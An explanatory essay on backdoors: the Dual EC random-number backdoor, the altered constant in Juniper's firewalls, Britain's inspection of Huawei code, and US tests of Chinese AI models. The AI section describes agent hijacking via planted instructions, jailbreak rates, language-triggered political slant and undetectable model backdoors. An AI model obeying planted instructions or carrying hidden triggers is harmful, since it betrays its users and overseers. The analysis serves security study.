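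Adam Young and Moti Yung described backdoors of this kind in the 1990s and named the study of them kleptography. A kleptographic device leaks its secrets encrypted with its maker's public key. Someone who takes the device apart may find the public key and realise that a leak is possible, but can't read what leaks without the maker's private key. In Dual EC, each output acts as an encrypted copy of the next state, and d is the private key. Theorists have since proved that some machine learning models can contain backdoors that are hard to detect for similar reasons.

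Such a backdoor appeals to an agency that wants to read other people's messages without letting rivals do the same. Two experts who later reviewed the standard for reports published by NIST (2014) disagreed about how well the backdoor would keep others out. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, called it "custom" rather than weak, provided that the NSA could keep its secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that it would also leave users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services. Felten's view seems safer, because a spy could steal d, and an intruder who can alter a product's code can replace Q with a point of their own, as happened in Juniper's firewalls.

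### Constants whose origin anyone can check

A designer can easily rule out this suspicion by putting some text through a hash function (a public procedure that scrambles its input so that nobody can control the result) and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. If the curve has no point with that x-coordinate, the designer changes the text slightly and tries again. The designer then publishes the text so that anyone can repeat the calculation. To cheat, the designer would need a text whose hash matched the x-coordinate of a point with a known link to P, and finding one is about as hopeless as calculating d directly. P needs no such treatment because it is the curve's usual starting point and was already fixed.

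A published seed may not be enough for other kinds of constant. NIST's recommended elliptic curves came from hashed seeds, but the NSA chose the seeds and did not say how. Felten pointed out that if the NSA had known of a secret weakness in one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until one produced a weak curve. He knew of no evidence that it had. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, found that how hard such a trick is depends on what explanation of a curve the public will accept. Trying many seeds would have helped little with Q, because a value of Q is weak only if someone knows how it relates to P.

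*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) reports that nobody seems ever to have used NIST's procedure for generating checkable points. The reasons lie in how Dual EC became a standard.

### How Dual EC became a standard

An American financial industry committee working under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) added Dual EC to a draft standard in 2003. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing its own standard without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, including Dual EC with the same P and Q. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

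John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, worked on both the ANSI and NIST standards. In October 2004 he emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the information needed to use the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could also have been generated in a similar way to the curve's standard point, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not seen the significance of Johnson's reply at the time.

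Others did recognize that the standard could contain a backdoor. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, applied for a patent that covered both using the backdoor and preventing it, for example by deriving Q from a hash. The US patent office asked the Defense Department whether to keep the application secret. The department saw no need, and the full text appeared online in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the problem to the ANSI committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.

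As a compromise, NIST added an appendix with instructions for users to generate their own points. In the same appendix, NIST recommended against doing so, and under another rule, anyone who did so could not get certification.

Meanwhile, in March 2006, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen had shown a different fault. Dual EC's output is slightly biased because the generator drops too few bits. For any 30-byte output, roughly half of the 65,536 ways of filling in the missing bits give a valid point on the curve, but the exact number varies, and outputs with more valid completions come up slightly more often. Gjøsteen could predict a bit about 0.1 percentage points better than chance. That is little use to an attacker, but a good generator should not allow it. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, improved the attack in May.

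The obvious remedy for the bias was to drop many more bits, which would also have disabled the backdoor. If the generator had dropped half of each x-coordinate, an attacker would have had to test 2^128 candidates instead of 2^16. Felten reports that the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias still in it.

### The 2007 talk and the years of use

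In March 2007 NIST revised Dual EC in a way that happened to help an attacker. Some programs mix extra input, such as the time, into the state whenever they request random numbers. In the 2006 version, this could defeat the backdoor. Someone who knew d could compute x(s₁P) from one output, but the generator mixed the input into s₁ before multiplying by P, so x(s₁P) was not the next state. The 2007 version updates the state once more at the end of each request, before any new input arrives, so the attacker can recover the updated state and then only has to guess the input.

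NIST said it added the extra step to protect earlier random numbers if someone later stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that reordering the steps would have been simpler and faster, and would have given the same protection without repairing the backdoor. The change attracted little attention. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the researchers who later studied the backdoor realised only in January 2014 that the extra step was a late addition.

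The wider cryptographic community learned of the possible backdoor in August 2007, when Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, gave a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They explained the attack and objected that nobody had stated how Q was derived, but were careful not to accuse NIST of planting anything. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers never to use Dual EC in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), published on Schneier on Security. He argued that it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly and that compatibility was no reason to keep it, because swapping one random number generator for another is easy. NIST responded that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and left the standard unchanged.

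Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that, but it was the default in BSAFE, a set of encryption tools that the American company RSA Security sold to other software makers. RSA had chosen it in 2004, two years before NIST's standard existed. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. According to Threatpost, BSAFE was part of many commercial and open-source packages besides RSA's own products, so many people may have relied on Dual EC without having heard of it.

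RSA denied having a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed, but it did not deny making a deal. Its chairman, Art Coviello, said that RSA's encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual EC the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. That is a decent reason to offer Dual EC but a poor one to make it the default, since NIST's standard contained three other generators, all much faster.

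In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that aimed, among other things, to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. *The New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and RSA warned developers not to use it even though it was RSA's own default, as Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recorded. NIST removed Dual EC from the draft of its revised standard in April 2014 and published the final version in 2015.

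### How exploitable real products were

A backdoor in a formula might be useless if real software revealed too little of the formula's output. Checkoway and colleagues tested this on four TLS libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and a certified version of the widely used open-source library OpenSSL. They did not know the NSA's d, so they replaced the standard points in each library with points whose d they knew. For three of the four, they had to work out how the compiled code worked to do this. Then they acted as eavesdroppers and tried to recover the secret keys.

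The attacks succeeded against all the libraries once the researchers had repaired a bug in OpenSSL. The times below are the longest the attacks could take on a small research cluster with 16 processors.

| Library | What limited the eavesdropper | Longest attack time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Very little: over 30 consecutive bytes of output were visible | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Only 28 consecutive bytes were visible | 64 minutes |
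| SChannel | 28 bytes from an earlier connection, or a partly disguised number from the same one | 63 minutes, or 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, repaired | The library mixed in extra input | About 1 second if the attacker knew the input; 83 minutes if only the exact microsecond was unknown; longer if more was |

The differences came from choices with no obvious connection to the backdoor. TLS normally reveals 28 bytes of a 32-byte x-coordinate, which leaves 32 bits to guess and about two billion points to test. The C version of BSAFE saved leftover bytes from one request to use in the next, so two public numbers in the same connection were consecutive pieces of the generator's output, and an eavesdropper could join them to get a full block.

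Besides decrypting a single connection, an attacker could sometimes impersonate the server. With some types of digital signature, one predictable random number is enough to work out the server's long-term signing key. Checkoway and colleagues recovered such keys in their tests.

They also found that BSAFE contained code for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that an NSA employee had co-written in 2008 at the Defense Department's request. Extended Random makes both sides of a connection send longer public random numbers, which would reduce the two billion points to about 32,768. The code was switched off in the version they studied. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no way that the addition improved security. It suggests that the NSA either wrongly believed the addition did so or paid for the work to make Dual EC easier to exploit.

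These experiments show that anyone who had d could have used it against real products with little effort, but not how often anyone did. Rivest thought the actual damage might be small because few people may have used Dual EC.

### Why laboratory validation passed it

American government agencies may buy encryption products only if an accredited laboratory has checked them under NIST's validation programme. More than 50 validated products included Dual EC. The laboratories ran each product on set inputs and compared its output with the output the standard required. This can catch programming mistakes, but it cannot detect a backdoor in the standard itself, because a product that follows the standard correctly will pass.

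Validation made things worse because the tests accepted only the standard P and Q, so a company that generated its own safe points would have failed. OpenSSL's developers knew about the possible backdoor and would have preferred their own points, but they used the NSA's points to get the certificate. The laboratories weren't reliable even at checking that products worked. The bug that Checkoway and colleagues had to repair in OpenSSL made the library fail its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so the certified version could not have run Dual EC.

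Shumow and Ferguson had less access than the laboratories. They needed only the published standard to ask what someone who had chosen Q could know. But insiders had found the same flaw years earlier. By the end of 2005, Kelsey had asked about Q, Ferguson had told the ANSI committee, and Certicom had described the attack in a patent application, but getting anyone with authority to act on the flaw was harder than finding it.

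The outside review that NIST commissioned in 2014 gives several reasons for this. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA, which had many. In notes on an early draft, Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to look over a passage about Dual EC and admitted, "I'm really blowing smoke here." ANSI's drafts were hard for outsiders to obtain. NIST's own publication named only NIST staff as authors, so readers could not tell that the NSA had supplied the generator. NIST first publicly traced P and Q to "designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA" in December 2013, in slides for an advisory board.

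NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Their answer to the first question depended on their trust in the NSA, but they could have answered the second from the published equations without judging the NSA's honesty.

NIST has since promised to list all co-authors, identify the NSA's contributions and answer public comments in public. It finalised its revised process in March 2016. Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough to stop another Dual EC, and put more hope in independent expertise and a different relationship with the NSA.

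### Is the backdoor proven?

Dual EC certainly allows a backdoor, as a line of algebra shows. The NSA generated the standard's two curve points, so there is little doubt that it could have had d, the secret number relating them. The dispute is over whether it deliberately kept d.

The evidence that the NSA put a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG is circumstantial but extensive. The NSA forbade Johnson to discuss generating Q in a way that others could check, and it opposed a correction to the bias that would also have closed the trapdoor. It reportedly paid to make the generator the default in a popular product, even though the generator was slow. The leaked documents describe a programme for inserting such trapdoors. After reviewing the case, Felten considered a trapdoor "highly likely", and Rivest wrote that the standard "almost certainly" contained one.

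Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security manager on the same panel, was more cautious. He saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by NIST or the NSA to weaken the algorithm, although he criticised the secrecy about the constants. Nobody has published d, and the newspapers never released the memos that *The New York Times* relied on. The NSA has not admitted to a backdoor. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 only that it was "regrettable" that the agency had kept supporting Dual EC after researchers found the potential trapdoor.

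Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in a May 2014 talk. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to choose their own parameters. He added that no critic had yet generated new parameters and shown that the attack worked in practice, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted a paper doing so the month before. George's account also doesn't explain why the NSA would pay RSA to spread a generator it expected nobody else to use, or why it would object to a checkable Q. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review panel, found the appeal to existing devices "very weak", since the two ends of a connection don't need to use the same generator. NIST could have approved new points without breaking anything already in service.

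If someone leaked d, anyone could prove the NSA's guilt by multiplying d by Q and checking that the result was P. Proving its innocence is probably impossible now, since no record could show that every copy of d had been destroyed. On the public evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the NSA built the backdoor on purpose, but it is much less clear whether the agency ever used it to read anyone's messages. Preneel thought that the panel had seen too few original documents to say whether NIST was complicit or merely negligent.

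## The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

In 2012 an intruder changed one constant in the software of the NetScreen firewalls made by Juniper Networks, a California company. The constant was Q, one of the two curve points in Dual EC. Whoever chose the new Q could probably decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private, and Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years before noticing. This one change was enough because Juniper's own engineers had modified the product in 2008 in a way that let anyone who knew d, the secret number behind Q, read its encrypted traffic.

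A firewall controls what traffic may enter a network. NetScreen devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that link a branch office to its head office over the public internet. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department.

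### What Juniper changed in 2008

In October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Juniper released ScreenOS 6.2, the first version of its firewalls' operating system to include Dual EC. Juniper kept the standard P but used its own Q, and has never explained how it chose that Q.

In the design, Dual EC was meant only to supply seeds to X9.31, a second, much faster generator that would produce the numbers the firewall used. The known attack needs Dual EC's raw output, which X9.31 would have scrambled with a cipher, so the design should have been safe even from someone who knew d.

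Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked out from the compiled software that X9.31 never ran in practice. The program keeps its random numbers in a 32-byte area of memory and uses a counter to track how much it has filled. It sets the counter to 0, fetches 32 bytes from Dual EC, puts them in this area temporarily and copies them to X9.31 as a seed and key. X9.31 should then overwrite the area, 8 bytes at a time, until the counter reaches 32. But the routine that fetches the seed uses the same counter and leaves it at 32. The program therefore treats the area as full, skips X9.31 and returns Dual EC's raw output.

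This error would not have been enough on its own. Version 6.2 contained five changes that together helped an eavesdropper who knew d.

| | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | What the eavesdropper gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 alone | Dual EC, meant to feed X9.31 | A generator with a usable secret |
| Counter | Private to the main routine | Shared with the seeding routine | Raw Dual EC output |
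| New seed | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | X9.31 skipped every time |
| Public random number | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | 2^16 candidates to test instead of 2^96 |
| Public numbers made in advance | No | Yes | Often, decryption from one recorded connection |

As in TLS, two devices setting up a VPN connection send each other public random numbers, here called nonces. A Juniper firewall used the same generator for its nonces and its private numbers for the key. A 20-byte nonce would have revealed only 20 of the 32 bytes of a point's x-coordinate, leaving too many possibilities to try. The new 32-byte nonce contained 30 bytes from one point, leaving 2 to guess, and 2 bytes from the next point, which let an eavesdropper check each guess. The VPN standard allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and most devices on the internet use 20. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no cryptographic advantage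 in using more.

The order in which ScreenOS generated the numbers also mattered, because the attack predicts only later outputs. ScreenOS generated nonces and private numbers in advance and filled its stock of nonces first. After a restart in a simple configuration, the generator's first four outputs became nonces and the next two became private numbers. The first connection used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its private number, so an eavesdropper could recover the generator's state from output 1 and run the generator forward to output 5.

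To test this, the researchers bought a Juniper firewall and installed a Q whose d they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. In one older type, the attacker must also know or guess a password that the two ends share, and the researchers used a known one. Another type encrypts the nonces, which stops the attack.

Several of the 2008 changes have innocent explanations. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier draft of the study, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues measured Dual EC as about 125 times slower than X9.31, which is a good reason to prepare numbers in advance. Programmers often share a counter by mistake. Juniper's decision to lengthen the nonce in the same release is harder to explain. The researchers could not settle the matter from the software alone, and Juniper has not released the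 internal emails and records of code changes that might settle it.

### What Juniper and its certificate promised

In October 2013, after NIST had advised against Dual EC, Juniper published a support article saying that ScreenOS used the generator in a way that "should not be vulnerable". The article cited the company's own curve points and the second generator, X9.31, but neither made the firewalls safe. A private choice of Q protects customers only if nobody knows its d, and by then the firewalls were shipping with the intruder's Q. X9.31 had not run in the default configuration since 2008. Juniper seems to have described its design without checking what the product did.

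An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS under NIST's validation programme, with X9.31 as its random number generator. Juniper did not submit Dual EC for certification. The laboratory did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Comparing a generator's output with known answers shows that the code works when called, but not that the program ever calls it.

The firewall also had a built-in test of this kind for Dual EC. The intruder replaced the test's stored answer along with Q, so the altered software passed the test. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that laboratories should trace every random number back to the function that made it, or record which parts of the code run. Either check could have exposed the skipped generator, but neither could have exposed the new Q.

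No one could have detected the new Q from the firewall's output either. The researchers found a small programming error that prevents the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce from being zero. In 600 truly random nonces, the chance of finding no zero in either position is less than 1%, so an observer could recognise a ScreenOS device from its traffic. But the error was present with both values of Q, so it could not reveal the change.

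### How outsiders found the new Q

On 17 December 2015, Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall (2015), disclosed in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®* that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code". He wrote that the code could let an attacker log in as an administrator or decrypt VPN connections. He gave no technical details, but Juniper released repaired software the same day, which anyone could compare with the version it replaced.

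Wong's *Juniper's backdoor* describes how people extracted the readable strings from both versions and saw changes in a few numbers next to the parameters of P-256, the curve that Dual EC uses. The German security consultant Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified one of these numbers as Q. CIO reported that the repair had restored the value Juniper used before version 6.3.0r12, which dated the tampering to 2012. Researchers did much of this work publicly on Twitter, and ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) was collecting their conversations two days after the announcement.

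The discovery didn't explain the attack, because X9.31 should have made the choice of Q irrelevant. Willem Pinckaers, another researcher, then spotted the shared counter, which several experienced colleagues had missed while looking for a bug in the same few lines.

The login backdoor was cruder, a master password disguised as debugging code. Rapid7 (2015) reports that an employee of the security company Fox-IT found it in six hours. A quick search turned up about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted logins from the internet, though some may not have run an affected version.

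Comparing versions worked well here because the repair changed very little and Juniper had announced that there was something to find. The comparison required no source code and no help from the company. Customers could have made the same comparison in 2012, when the altered version came out, but nobody is known to have done so. A routine update contains many legitimate changes, and a new constant does not look malicious. Checking that the software was a genuine Juniper release would not have helped, because the altered version was a genuine release. The method would also reveal less about an AI model, since further training usually changes a large share of the weights slightly and no single number stands out.

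Comparing two versions shows only what changed between them, so it could not establish whether Juniper's original Q was safe. To find the flaws from 2008, the researchers had to reverse-engineer dozens of releases.

### A repair that kept Dual EC

Juniper's first repair put the old Q back but kept Dual EC and the faulty counter. If anyone knew the d for the old Q, the repair restored their access. Cryptography Engineering (2015) points out that Juniper could have ruled this out by deriving Q from the hash of a piece of text, but there is no evidence that it did.

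In *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* (January 2016), Worrall still maintained that the repaired software was sufficient, "notwithstanding issues with" the second generator. He also announced that Juniper would replace both generators in the first half of that year. According to Checkoway and colleagues, Juniper made this commitment only after the press had covered their results.

As far as is publicly known, nobody can calculate d from Q, but this has recently become less certain. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read new NSA guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. If they are, whoever has the method could calculate d for both of Juniper's points and decrypt VPN traffic recorded years ago. Calculating d for the older point would not show whether anyone knew it in 2008, because every Q has a corresponding d.

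### Who asked for Dual EC, and who changed it

In 2016, Juniper told the security researcher Andy Isaacson that it had installed Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). Juniper later confirmed to members of Congress that a customer had asked for Dual EC, but would not name the customer. Bloomberg identified the customer as the Defense Department, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said that the department had made some future contracts conditional on Dual EC, and that Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. The department would not discuss the matter.

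The four sources are anonymous, but their account fits what Juniper has admitted. The account does not show that the NSA could read Juniper's traffic. To do so through Dual EC, the agency would have needed to supply Q or obtain d from Juniper. If Juniper really generated its own Q and did not keep d, adding Dual EC would not have let the agency read the traffic. In a letter that Rep. Stephen Lynch's office published, members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested the different points. Senator Ron Wyden, who signed the letter, later complained that the NSA refused to answer his questions. The agency had told his staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report, but then said it could not find the report.

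Bloomberg attributes the tampering to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Its sources are two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to them, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, then returned and changed Q on the server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper detected the theft but took it for an attempt to steal trade secrets. Two people also told Reuters that investigators blamed China. The Chinese government denies involvement in hacking, and nobody has published the technical evidence.

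Bloomberg reports that the hackers added the master password after returning in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release that they date to April 2013. They warn that their sources for dates disagree, so either date could be wrong. Chinese responsibility is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly what unnamed people told reporters.

In June 2020, sixteen members of Congress asked Juniper what its investigation had found. In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to change its source code. It added that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. This may well be true of the break-in itself, but Dual EC then gave the intruder a way to read customers' traffic. According to Claims Journal, Juniper also told the lawmakers that it had never investigated why it installed Dual EC.

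No victims other than Juniper have come forward. That is weak evidence that there were no others, because Juniper warned customers that there was no way to tell whether someone had decrypted their VPN traffic.

### Taking over another party's backdoor

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for access that only it can use, and Dual EC seems to offer such access. The Juniper intruder did not need to steal the secret, although critics of such schemes have mostly worried about theft. Replacing Q gave the intruder a working key and made the old one useless, so even perfect protection of the original d would not have helped.

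To tamper with version 6.1, the intruder would have had to add a new generator, expose its raw output and lengthen the nonce. Each change would have given Juniper's engineers another chance to notice something odd. From version 6.2 onwards, the intruder only had to replace Q and a test answer.

This lesson holds whether or not anyone intended the original weakness as a backdoor, because an intruder could exploit the 2008 arrangement equally well if it was an accident. It is less clear how much the existing weakness helped the intruder avoid discovery. Someone who can rewrite a company's source code can do harm in many ways, and the crude master password also survived until the 2015 review. But the password let intruders into one device at a time and left a small record unless they deleted it, while the new Q let them read intercepted traffic without touching the customer's firewall.

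## Government inspection of Huawei equipment and of Chinese AI models

Researchers had to work backwards from the compiled software to find out what Juniper's firewalls did. British inspectors had the source code that programmers at the Chinese company Huawei wrote for its telecoms equipment, and they studied it for years. They found hundreds of security flaws, which the British government blamed on poor engineering. Since 2025 an American government centre has tested Chinese AI models, but it does not report any search for hidden triggers in its published findings.

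### A centre that Huawei paid for

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, began buying from Huawei in 2005, and officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 parliamentary report. In 2010, after other British operators had also become customers, the government persuaded Huawei to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

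Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, which grew from 22 people in 2013 to 39 in 2020. Staff members needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 had to leave. The director in 2013 was a former deputy director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and controlled the centre's hiring and budget.

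The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and objected when it learned otherwise. It thought a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to give enough assurance and wanted GCHQ to employ the inspectors. A review by the National Security Adviser, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), kept them on Huawei's payroll, mainly because Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have made it harder to show code to outsiders.

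The government added an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and it published a report every year. The accountants Ernst & Young checked annually whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, staffing or choice of work. They found only minor faults, such as late deliveries of equipment, but their job did not include judging the quality of the inspections.

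### Matching the source code to the product

Inspectors prefer to read source code because people can follow it, but the equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from source code. A dishonest supplier could therefore show inspectors clean source code and install a binary made from different code.

To check that the supplier's binary was built from the source code they reviewed, inspectors can compile the source themselves and compare the two binaries. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) calls a match "binary equivalence". The comparison is easy if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same file. In practice, binaries often include harmless details such as the time of compilation, so HCSEC accepted files that weren't identical if someone could explain the differences.

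HCSEC first tried this in 2011. The attempt failed because, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. The inspectors had therefore been examining incomplete code for about six years. Nobody has shown that the missing parts contained anything malicious, but the inspectors could not have found malicious code in parts they never received.

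Even with all the code, HCSEC could not reproduce most of the binaries. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes a chaotic build process. Some of Huawei's compilers could produce different output from the same source, or output that depended on the machine's settings. Build machines still held files from earlier builds, and components with the same version number had different contents. Huawei and HCSEC made the build repeatable for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it did not work with the rest of their software.

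By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds. Huawei promised binary equivalence for everything it sold to British operators from December 2020. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ responsible for the inspections, doubted this would last, because Huawei was achieving it through a special project for Britain instead of through its normal software development.

A match shows only that the inspectors have read the code the product was built from. Juniper's firewalls would probably have passed, since the altered constant was in the company's own code. If the inspectors use the supplier's compiler and it is rigged to insert a backdoor, it will insert the backdoor in their copy too, and the two binaries will still match.

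The inspectors also had to deal with several versions of one product. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said all five came from a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and so could not rely on inspections in other countries. Such inspections can miss a weakness if a supplier gives customers different versions, as Crypto AG did when it supplied sound machines to Switzerland and weak ones to other customers.

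### Hundreds of flaws and their likely cause

The oversight board said in its 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. The centre examined 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography.

HCSEC examined the software of one 4G base station and found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, an encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in one copy would have left it in the others. A later release had only six complete copies, but still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

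The inspectors also found signs of concealment. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safer alternatives to certain functions that can overwrite neighbouring memory. In places, someone had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one. Anyone reading the main code would still see the approved name. The NCSC suspected that developers were hiding bad practice. If so, this suggests they were trying to get past Huawei's own checks.

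The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgement fits the flaws found, which were crude, numerous and usable by many kinds of attacker. A spy agency would usually prefer access that rivals can't share. But an agency could hide one deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones, and it would look like another mistake. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that nobody could go through over a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything.

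The board's report did not confirm that Huawei's products were free of backdoors, but Huawei (2019) announced that the report "confirms that so-called 'backdoors' in Huawei technology do not exist". The NCSC had given its opinion only about the defects it knew of, and it expected to find more in products that HCSEC had not yet examined. Crypto AG had made similar use of the Swiss police's inconclusive inquiry.

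For a network operator, repairing a flaw matters more than knowing its origin, because the repair keeps out both spies and criminals. Huawei repaired flaws when told to, though one repair in 2019 added a command that switched off other protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that the company had fixed every vulnerability reported in 2020 but had made "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software.

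### CAISI's tests of Chinese AI models

The American counterpart for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence." In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek therefore could not see the questions or substitute another model.

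The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

| What CAISI tested | DeepSeek compared with American models |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks |
| Agent hijacking | 12 times as likely, on average, to follow an attacker's planted instructions |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) | Answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% |
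| Political narratives | Repeated four times as many false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party |

The hijacking and jailbreak figures are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while doing a job, such as an email or web page. CAISI had developed its methods on simulated offices, travel bookings, chat channels and bank accounts, where it could see whether the agent carried out the hidden instructions. In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

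These weaknesses are dangerous, but anyone can exploit them, as with Huawei's bugs, and they are little evidence of whom a model serves. They also vary among Chinese models. CAISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. This variation between developers makes weak safety training a more likely explanation than a common instruction from Beijing.

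CAISI's political tests were more relevant to loyalty. In November 2025, it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. CAISI reports that the model agreed with about 26% of a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the slant. The language in effect acted as a trigger, but probably nobody tried to hide it, since Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the official line and Chinese users can see the results.

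Later evaluations were narrower. CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of about two months. To combine many tests into one score, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits them to the formula

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

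On the published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The score is useful for comparing capability, but it would hardly change if a model deliberately did worse work for a few chosen customers.

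In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking mention no test for hidden triggers and, apart from the political questions, none for favouritism towards a particular customer or government. The government may have done such work in secret. The November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China has a classified annex.

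### What the inspections could have found

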